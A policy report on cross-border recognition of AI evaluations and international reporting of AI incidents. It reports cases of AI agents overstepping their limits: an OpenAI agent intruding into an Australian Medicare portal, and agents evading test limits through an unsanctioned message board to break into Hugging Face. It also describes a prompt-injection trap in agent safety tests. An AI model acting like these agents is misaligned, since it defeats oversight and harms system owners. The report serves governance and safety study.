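On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, which it uses for every company's model. Astra scored 99.9% on a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the information available to a model while it works.

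Both scores are valid. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, and it is the better one for ranking models, while the higher score better indicates what a well-equipped user could get out of Astra. Two countries might both require extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80% on a dangerous task. If one tested with a standard harness and the other with the developer's, the same model could need the safeguards in only one country, even though both regulators had measured it accurately.

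To use a foreign result, a government needs to know at least six things:

- **The model version.** This includes the company that ran the model and whether its safeguards were on. Two providers can run the same weights with different numerical precision or context lengths, which changes what the model can do.
- **The task set.** A model may behave differently on the same tasks in another language.
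- **The harness.** The tools and the limit on tokens belong here.
- **The effort spent on elicitation**, which means drawing out the model's abilities by improving prompts and settings.
- **The scoring.** An agent that starts a harmful task and then stops could pass under one rule and fail under another.
- **The uncertainty.** A score without a margin of error can make two equal models look different.

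The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives an example of the last point in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by its parent department. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model that scores 87% may be no better. For two models with success rates p₁ and p₂ on n questions each, the margin of error on the difference is about

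1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With 100 questions per model, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, much more than the 4-point difference. The evaluator would need about 610 questions per model to reduce the margin to 4 points, or fewer if both models answered the same questions and the evaluator compared their results question by question.

### The Network's joint tests

The Network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have published three joint exercises, designed to improve their methods rather than to decide whether particular models were safe.

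| Exercise | Participants | Models | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | 14, tested by the US only |
| Published February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and UK led; Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya and Korea took part; US helped with analysis | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Safeguards on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks; cyber tasks | 10 |
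| Published July 2025 | The same nine, without the US | Unnamed | Agents facing fraud, data leaks and cyber tasks | 9 |

In the 2024 pilot, the American team measured 96.4% on the mathematics test and the Singaporean team measured 89.9%, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The teams exchanged code and records and found that the scores differed because their software extracted the final answer from the model's replies in different ways and because they had set different limits on how long the model could reason. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

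The British score was 94.8%, plus or minus 0.6 points, still 1.6 points below the American score. That gap is larger than the margin stated by either the British or the American team, and Singapore stated no margin. The teams' results on this test of school arithmetic were close enough for most purposes, but only after weekly meetings and a joint search through the code.

On the reading test, the teams' results differed because they had chosen to put different amounts of effort into elicitation, so debugging could not remove the difference. The American team spent more time on its prompts, asked the model to reason step by step, and measured 82.7%. The Singaporean and British teams used basic instructions and measured 77.5% and 73.3%.

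For the cyber tasks in the second exercise, the members agreed on prompts beforehand and used Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved time and made the analysis more robust. Grading was difficult because human reviewers disagreed with the automated grader in several languages, especially ones with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Even within a single language, reviewers found that the detailed guides left room for interpretation. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the exercise's purpose as a shared way to test models across many languages.

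Grading agents was even harder. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the members gave two agents 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing hidden instructions to send away private data. Human reviewers judged that the better agent handled between 33% and 57% of the tasks safely, depending on the language. Two AI models graded the same records. One model's pass or fail verdicts differed from the humans' on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other's on 23% to 41%.

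In some disputed cases, an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask the user a question. The human reviewers failed the agent for partly complying, while some AI graders passed it because it had not finished. A country that accepts a foreign test with automated grading should therefore ask for a sample that people have checked, preferably in its own language. It should also ignore small gaps between languages, since a gap of 2 percentage points is only three tasks out of 156 and the members ran each combination only once.

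In the cyber part of the exercise, Britain, the EU and Australia ran the same baseline test and then changed one setting at a time. Most changes, including removing a tool or rewording the prompt, made little difference. One model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder benchmark, but doubling its token limit to 5 million hardly helped.

This seems to conflict with the Astra result, but the models in the exercise were probably too weak to use the extra resources. AISI's cyber tests showed that newer models do benefit from larger token limits. An institute therefore can't assume a setting that had no effect on one generation of models will have none on the next.

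### The practice the Network has agreed

In February 2026 the members published eight points of consensus, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For example, evaluators should state their objective beforehand, report enough detail for others to repeat the test, and estimate uncertainty. The US agency NIST also published the list, in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Technical cooperation had therefore continued despite the disagreement between the US and UK governments over regulation.

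In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published more detailed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It tells evaluators always to use the same scoring when they compare models, but allows them to vary prompts and settings if the aim is to find each model's best performance. Under this rule, both of Astra's scores are legitimate, as long as whoever reports one explains what it is for.

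The guidance also addresses a common error in elicitation, which is to improve prompts on the same questions used for the final score. The prompts may then fit those particular questions, and the score may overstate the model's ability. The Network suggests exploring with a few questions, tuning on 70% to 80% of the set, and keeping the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. Scoring on fewer questions makes the result less precise. With 200 questions and a quarter held back, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points, compared with 5.5 points if all 200 were scored. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a very large set can hold back more.

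Evaluators should also record all inputs and outputs, the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and every setting. The three teams used much the same records to find their mistake in 2024.

However, the guidance covers only automated tests of what models can do, using existing question sets. It leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards, models' tendencies to misbehave, and studies of how much a model helps people, and it does not explain how to interpret results. Most of the evidence behind the British warnings came from the kinds of test it omits. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will pay particular attention to agents next.

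Tests of complete systems will be harder to share than tests of models. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* argues that a system test must reflect the system's setting, users and purpose. A Singaporean test of a hospital assistant might therefore be of little use to a Kenyan hospital that uses the same model with different records and staff.

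### Agreements between pairs of institutes

Britain and the United States signed the first major agreement of this kind in April 2024. UK AISI lists the agreement's aims as joint tests, shared research, shared access to models and staff exchanges. The two countries' AI safety institutes published their first results that November, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks because the institutes had run "separate but complementary tests" in parallel. The institutes published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 in December.

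Separate tests can cover more, but they do not show whether one institute could have relied on the other's work. To find that out, both institutes have to measure the same thing, as participants in the Network's pilot did. The two countries have continued to cooperate and tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026.

Britain signed an agreement with Australia's institute in May 2026 to work on best practice in evaluation and share research findings. In June it issued a joint statement with Germany about understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI. UK AISI's summaries of the agreement and the statement do not mention the countries accepting each other's results.

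Britain's renewed partnership with Canada, announced in October, goes a little further. According to the text in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*, the two countries promise to work on interoperable standards "to enable recognition" of good security practices, but they do not yet agree to recognise anything. The partnership also provides for coordinated evaluations, possible staff exchanges, and the sharing of sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

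### Technical standards

Burnham had promised that AISI would propose standards before the next G20 meeting, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* places in Miami. AISI does not seem to have published them by early December. On 3 December, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, still described the standards as something to develop with India and other countries, according to Asianet Newsable's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*.

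In October, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out a plan to work with developers on good practice that could later inform formal standards. AISI said it was not trying to impose requirements. Developers know which controls are practical, so their help should make the standards more usable. But if AISI needs their agreement, they may resist standards they would find hard to meet.

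The companies may also write their own standards. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the three companies were planning a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. A government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. A foreign government would have much less reason to trust an AI body that had no such supervisor and took its money from the companies it judged.

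The formal international standards bodies have made more progress on how companies manage AI than on what frontier models can do. In 2023 the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against it. Certification shows that a company has procedures for identifying and handling risks, but not that a given model would refuse to help with a weapon. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) said that earlier international standards work had concentrated on market efficiency and ethical concerns, and suggested that the government institutes could help with frontier safety.

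A published standard is also not binding on its own. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes an emerging division of labour in which standards bodies write technical requirements, governments enforce them and independent evaluators check compliance.

### Criteria, accreditation and peer checks

Mutual recognition means that one country accepts another's test or audit instead of repeating it. If the EU AI Office wanted to use an audit done under the Illinois law after 2028, the two sides would first need common criteria. The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework, so an overall verdict of "substantially complied" would be of little use to the Office. Some of the underlying findings would be more useful, such as who can copy the weights or whether staff ran a promised test before release.

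The two sides could therefore agree on a core list of checks, with the same evidence and pass marks, and each add its own requirements. Each would still decide how to act on the findings. This would suit governments that want to keep different rules. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's Prime Minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical cooperation in November but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

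The EU would also need to know that the auditor was competent. Accreditation is a formal check of competence by a body that does not do the audits. The accrediting body could give the auditor a practice case with known flaws, watch part of a real audit, and examine the auditor's finances for ties to developers. California's plan to designate verification organisations could grow into something similar.

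An accrediting body might approve weak auditors to attract business to its own country. Peer checks, in which accrediting bodies in different countries inspect one another, are meant to prevent this. A body that fails loses recognition for every auditor it has approved. Testing laboratories in other industries have used such a system since 2000, when members of the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation signed a mutual recognition arrangement.

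Peer checks need several qualified bodies, and few countries have enough specialists in frontier AI to staff one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes that a network of AI safety institutes oversee audits of models, information security and governance. This would make use of existing experts, but some institutes would need new powers and more independence. Other countries might not trust the US centre to judge a foreign auditor fairly while its mandate includes resisting foreign regulation.

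### What evaluators can share

The receiving country needs enough detail to judge a test or audit, but some details would help an attacker. ISED recommends openness by default and distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer.

| Material | Public | Trusted governments | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, method, settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
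| Biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber questions and answers | Only how the evaluator built and checked them, perhaps with invented examples | After vetting, if they need them | After vetting, if it needs them |
| Working jailbreaks | General description only | Through secure channels | Yes, so that it can fix them |
| Questions reserved for future tests | No | Under strict controls | No, because it could train on them |

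The last row goes somewhat beyond ISED, which recommends keeping a large share of test questions unpublished and suggests that impartial outsiders hold them.

The Paris Call of November 2026 envisages a public directory of non-sensitive results. This would help countries that have no testers, but they would still have to take the most important findings on trust. The Five Eyes channels exclude most of the Network, including Japan, Kenya and the EU. A country outside these channels could ask to send one vetted specialist to watch a test, or supply a few secret questions for the tester to include. If it supplied questions, it would see the results on those questions without receiving the rest of the test.

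### The right to retest

When governments recognize one another's evaluations, an error in one becomes more serious because many governments may repeat it. If five countries rely on a single evaluation that has a 20% chance of missing a certain danger, there is a 20% chance that all five miss it. If one of them also runs an equally good independent test, the chance that both tests miss the danger falls to 4%. The real improvement would be smaller because evaluators use similar methods, so a retest is most useful when it uses different ones.

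A receiving country should therefore keep the right to retest and use it on a few results chosen at random, on any result that new evidence contradicts, and on how well safeguards work in its own languages. If a full audit cost $1 million and a spot check cost $100,000, one full audit and spot checks in nine other countries would cost the developer $1.9 million, compared with $10 million for separate audits in all ten.

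A second country can retest a closed model, unlike an open-weight one, only if the developer keeps the tested version available and gives that country access to it. The recognition agreement or national law would have to require the developer to do both. A right to retest would be of little use if the developer could refuse, as AISI's reported lack of access to Anthropic's latest model shows.

If the retest gives a different result, the two teams should compare code and records before either accuses the other of a bad test. In the 2024 pilot, a gap of more than six points had ordinary causes.

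### Aircraft certification as a precedent

Civil aviation has used most of these arrangements for decades. A manufacturer applies to its home authority, which is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for Boeing and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for Airbus. The authority checks the design against published standards and issues a type certificate. The foreign authority then validates the certificate without repeating the whole process, concentrating on matters such as new technology or differences between the two sets of rules. A US-EU agreement has governed this work since 2011. It sets up joint oversight boards and protects confidential data, and each side can still act on its own safety concerns.

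The system failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA certified the aircraft in 2017, and EASA validated it the same month. Two crashes, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a flight control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, as American law allows. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found in its 2019 report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, that the FAA had known too little about MCAS and been too little involved to assess it independently. Foreign authorities had relied on the FAA and therefore on Boeing, and their additional approvals added little safety if they rested on the same incomplete information.

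Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful during development. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft* (2020) that FAA flight test staff knew of the change but key certification engineers did not. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by testing an early version of a model and applying the result to a later version with better tools or wider permissions.

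Foreign authorities' independence did help after the second crash. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and EASA on 12 March, a day before the FAA. EASA later did its own analysis and test flights before clearing the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA. But the authorities did not use their right to act alone until people had died, so it did not prevent the crashes.

An AI agreement should require each evaluator to report which findings it checked itself and which it took from the developer. The receiving country could then focus its retests on claims that only the developer had checked. That country should also expect a recognised result to expire much sooner than an aircraft type certificate, because AI models change faster than aircraft designs, which airlines fly largely unchanged for decades.

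Governments currently have much less to recognise in AI than they had in aviation, because AISI and the US centre do not certify models and the Network's members have not agreed on how to test agents. Governments that begin by exchanging evidence about open-weight models could include closed models once developers are required to give the second country access.

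## Reporting serious incidents across borders

Tests and audits will miss some dangers, so governments also need to hear quickly when a frontier model causes harm. OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems at least twice in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems, but Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, did not know about the attack on its systems until OpenAI emailed it almost three months later. The reporting rules governments have written so far would have only partly shortened that delay and would not have guaranteed that Australia was told at all.

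### Incidents and near misses

The OECD's draft definition, described in techUK's *OECD incident report* (2024), treats an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts events that could have caused harm. The EU's code of practice uses the term "near miss" for cases where a serious incident could have happened but did not. For example, it is a near miss if an agent gets out of its sandbox and staff stop it before it reaches anyone else's computers, but an incident if the agent enters a hospital's network and disrupts treatment.

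A reporting rule must specify which incidents count, who must report them, to whom and how soon, what stays confidential, and who else must be warned. These choices depend on the report's purpose. A hospital under attack needs a few facts within hours, while engineers who want to prevent the next attack need a full analysis that may take months. One report can't meet both needs well, so a good rule requires a short early warning and a longer account later.

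### The deadlines in current rules

The European code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), comes closest to this. A company that signs it sends an initial report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and notes anything it does not yet know. It then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and within 60 days after that sends a final version with an analysis of the causes. It also agrees to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media and research papers.

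Signing is voluntary, but the EU AI Act itself requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The European Commission (2025) separates this duty from the one for high-risk AI systems, such as some medical software, so a single incident could have to be reported under both.

California's rule is much narrower. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

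- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

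Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed. Under this law, a developer that discovers its weights have been stolen does not have to report the theft until somebody is hurt, although a warning would be most useful before then.

New York uses the same four definitions in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. California's period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that was still investigating could argue that it had not yet discovered anything. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the period can also start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The European code likewise covers cases where there is a reasonable suspicion that the company's model was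 the cause.

Two other documents aim to make reporting more consistent between countries. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident. These would let officials in different countries compare incidents on the same basis, but the framework does not require anyone to report, and each country decides how to respond. In July 2026, the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, proposed a mandatory reporting deadline of about 72 hours. According to the Free Press Journal, the group cited similar rules in aviation, nuclear safety and public health, and did not want a global regulator.

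| Rule | What counts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to infrastructure, security, life, health, rights, property or the environment | From awareness of the model's involvement: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| California SB 53 | The four kinds above | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | State Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
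| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same four kinds | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | An office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
| OECD framework | AI incidents generally | None | Each country decides |
| Strategic Foresight Group proposal | Includes stolen weights, harmful AI cyberattacks, failed biological safeguards and systems that exceed their limits | About 72 hours | Not yet settled |

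The two American laws have another gap. Every frontier developer must report serious incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined for failing to do so. A small laboratory with a very capable model could leave an incident unreported without risking a fine.

### The Medicare and Hugging Face cases

OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia, the agent got into a Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. The company said it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

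Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the intrusion nine days after the email.

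OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the time before the email "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, was more critical at a parliamentary hearing in October, saying the company had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

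The Hugging Face attack became public much faster. In July, OpenAI's agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and broke into Hugging Face's platform. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood published reports on the attack, and METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The following week, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Britain's AI minister to ask what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether they were adequate (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

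The Medicare portal's owner had not noticed the attack, so it could not warn others or demand answers. It depended entirely on the developer to search its own records and disclose the attack.

### What the deadlines would have changed

The Australian government counted 84 days between the agent's access and OpenAI's email. Every deadline starts only when the developer knows of or suspects an incident. The table below shows how the rules would have applied if OpenAI first learned of the breach on 12 August, the latest date the documents allow. It assumes that New York's law was already in force and that the Strategic Foresight Group's 72-hour period starts at discovery.

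| Rule | Would the breach have counted? | Report due | Days after access |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Probably not | 15 August | 58 |
| Strategic Foresight Group proposal | Probably | 15 August | 58 |
| EU code | Yes, if it was a serious breach | 17 August | 60 |
| California | Probably not | 27 August | 70 |
| OpenAI's actual email | | 10 September | 84 |

Even an instant report on 12 August would have come 55 days after the access. Stricter deadlines could therefore have cut at most 29 of the 84 days, and only better monitoring could have cut the rest. A government gains much more by making developers check their agents' activity every day than by shortening its reporting deadline from 15 days to three.

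The American definitions are the other weak point, because two of the best-known AI incidents of 2026 might fall outside these laws on frontier-model incidents. In the Medicare case, nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agent got around the portal's defences rather than deceiving OpenAI. The Hugging Face agents did evade their developer's limits, but OpenAI could argue that they did not use deception, or that the attack did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

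A report might also have reached only the developer's home authority. California's emergency office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments. New York's office may share them with "other governmental entities", which could include foreign ones. Under the European code, the report would have gone to Brussels. None of these rules requires the developer to warn the owner of the system its model entered, though data protection or other laws sometimes do. OpenAI could have met every reporting deadline without Services Australia learning of the weakness in its portal.

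Australia is now working on its own reporting duty. In November, its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is to consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this does not yet create a duty or set a start date. The wording is promising because it covers a model's behaviour as well as how much harm it does, so it would probably include another case like this one. OpenAI told the October hearing that it would welcome mandatory reporting.

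### Warning the right people

The developer should have to warn the affected organisation directly and tell the government of that organisation's country at the same time. The first warning need only state which system the model entered, when it did so, whether it still has access, and who can answer questions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) predicts that many governments will want reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. If the developer warned only its home government, the affected country would depend on that government's willingness to pass the warning on, which is unreliable between rivals and sometimes even between allies.

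Each country also needs a contact point staffed day and night. Katy Gallagher, the Australian minister responsible for the public service, said staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. A daily check is too slow if, as Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said, the usual time between finding a weakness and exploiting it has fallen from about two and a half years to ten hours. A register of developers' security teams would let staff tell real warnings from hoaxes. New York will collect half of the information for such a register, since each large developer must name three people who can answer officials' questions.

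Informal contact with AI companies is no substitute for formal incident reporting. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive in early September, about a week before the government formally heard of the breach. Diplomatic arrangements such as the US-China incident channel and the Paris Call's alert commitments will also need staff who know which hospital or ministry to phone.

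### A shared severity scale

Countries have no agreed way to decide which incidents deserve an international alert. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no operational criteria for this and proposed a common framework that would leave each country free to choose its response. A simple scale might look like this:

| Level | Example | Who hears | How soon |
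|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff stop an agent before it reaches an outside system | National institutes and other developers, without names | Every three months |
| 2 | An agent enters an outside system but does no lasting damage | The system's owner and both governments | 24 hours |
| 3 | A thief takes a model's weights, or an agent disrupts a public service | All contact points | 24 hours |
| 4 | Lives are at risk in several countries, or nobody can stop the model | All contact points and heads of government | At once |

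The Medicare breach would be at level 2. The Australian Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, called its privacy consequences minor, and a scale based only on damage might have put it below the level for any alert. But other governments would want to know that an agent with an ordinary research task had broken into a government system. A useful scale therefore has to consider both the damage an incident causes and what it reveals about a developer's control of its models.

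The developer would usually propose the first rating because it has the records, but it has a reason to choose a low one. Either government should be able to raise the rating.

### Whistleblowers

A reporting duty doesn't help if managers keep quiet about an incident, and employees may be the only other people who know about it. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain staff for disclosing a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give employees who use it monthly updates. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

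These protections are strong but cover only the few employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who came across the Medicare records by chance might not qualify. They apply to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the authority to act. An employee who reported to the Australian government would have to rely on older Californian employment law, which SB 53 leaves in place. The European code offers weaker protection still, only listing an absence of retaliation as one example of a healthy risk culture.

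Countries could extend the same protection to disclosures made to each other's contact points. Companies would reasonably worry about leaks, but a frustrated employee might otherwise call a journalist, who is a riskier recipient than an official with a duty of confidentiality.

### Joint exercises and near misses

Governments can find the weak points in a cross-border reporting system by running joint exercises. In one scenario, a developer in one country might discover late on a Friday that its agent had entered a water company's network in another. The organisers would measure how long the warning took to reach someone who could disconnect the network. They would also send a hoax warning to see whether staff could tell the two apart. The results could be compared with the real Medicare case, where it took 29 days to get from documentation to email, a day and a half to reach the first reader,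 and nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Few of the countries in Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's study had stable arrangements for such alerts and exercises, so most governments would have to set them up almost from scratch.

Developers can learn more from near misses than from incidents because near misses are more common. Suppose five developers each have 20 near misses a year, and one incident occurs for every 50 near misses. Each developer would see an incident about once every two and a half years. Together they would have 100 near misses a year to study, and could find out which sandbox settings fail most often.

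Current rules make little use of near misses. Under the European code, companies should include patterns of near misses in the report on a related serious incident, and update a model's risk assessment if near misses undermine it. They do not have to report each near miss separately. The American laws do not mention near misses, although they would require companies to report some deceptive behaviour by a model even if it had done no harm.

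There is some evidence that one company's disclosure helps others find similar incidents of their own. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, Anthropic searched its own test records and found intrusions, some of them months old. If developers had shared such cases in the spring, OpenAI might have tightened its tests before July.

### Legal exposure, secrecy and over-reporting

Companies fear that a report will become evidence against them. The fear is reasonable in Australia, where the government is considering both a duty to report harm by a model and a criminal offence of failing to prevent it, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. Suppose a report raises the chance of a $50 million court judgment by 10 percentage points. The report then costs the company $5 million on average, five times California's maximum fine for failing to report.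 Fines of that size will not lead a company that thinks only about money to report an incident unless it expects someone else to expose it.

The European Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that this may not hold in practice. According to HeadTopics, Australia is expected to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties. A sensible version of this protection would reduce penalties for companies that report promptly and honestly but still let victims sue over the harm, so that a company could not escape responsibility for a careless test just by reporting it.

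The need for secrecy is a better reason to delay publishing an incident than to delay warning the affected system's owner. If OpenAI had published details of the Medicare breach before Services Australia fixed the portal, other attackers could have used the same weakness. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's disclosure policy puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track". That makes sense for public disclosure, but the system's owner needs to be told privately and immediately. California and New York already exempt incident reports from public records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. Australia's government also withheld information when it published its review's recommendations without the findings, so other countries can't check the reasoning behind recommendations they might adopt.

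Over-reporting is the most practical of the three problems. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day to review old records. If a government office received 2,000 reports a year and spent half a day on each, it would need about five full-time staff. If a vague definition produced ten times as many reports, the office would need about 45, more than the 36 people in the AI Office's unit for evaluating models. Without them, it would either skim the reports or fall behind, and could miss a serious incident.

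California's narrow definition avoids this flood, but it would probably have missed the Medicare breach. Governments would do better to require urgent reports only for actual intrusions, stolen weights and serious harm, and to collect near misses in batches. The European code already lets a company combine similar incidents in one report. A common form based on the OECD's criteria would save further work by letting a developer send the same facts to several governments. New York and California each allow their officials to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. They could extend this to foreign rules, provided the report still reached the country where the harm occurred.

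## Negotiating an agreement and checking that it is kept

No international agreement yet obliges a developer to warn a foreign government about an incident, accept a foreign audit or stop a dangerous training run. Since July 2026 governments have signed, discussed or proposed six sets of commitments that touch on these tasks. All six are voluntary so far, and none has a published method for checking compliance. They differ in how many states they include, whether they involve companies and how much they cover.

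### Small groups and universal forums

All 20 members of the G20 backed the Carolina Principles of September. The United States, China and Russia could all agree to the principles because they require very little. According to Business Standard, members should make rules sector by sector, avoid creating new regulators for AI, and consider what is lost by delaying useful products. InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026) lists the six subjects of the ministers' accompanying statement, which include innovation, skills, intellectual property and technical standards, but not safety.

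Unanimous agreements tend to be weak because each additional state is another that might reject a demanding clause. If each state independently had a 95% chance of accepting the clause, two states would both accept it 90% of the time, 20 states would all accept it 36% of the time, and all 193 members of the United Nations would accept it about 0.005% of the time. The true odds are better because governments influence one another, but negotiators still tend to remove any clause that one member strongly dislikes.

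The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought together 170 countries in Geneva in July. Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, led the discussions on safety. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they report some common ground on how to begin governing AI. They also propose that developers release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, but the 170 countries have not adopted this proposal. The next round is in May 2027. A forum of this size is valuable mainly because it includes countries that would otherwise have no say.

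The smallest group that could make a useful agreement is the United States and China. An agreement between them could cover most frontier training, but other countries would have to accept whatever the two decided.

France tried working with a group of willing states and companies. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting, partly by video, that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

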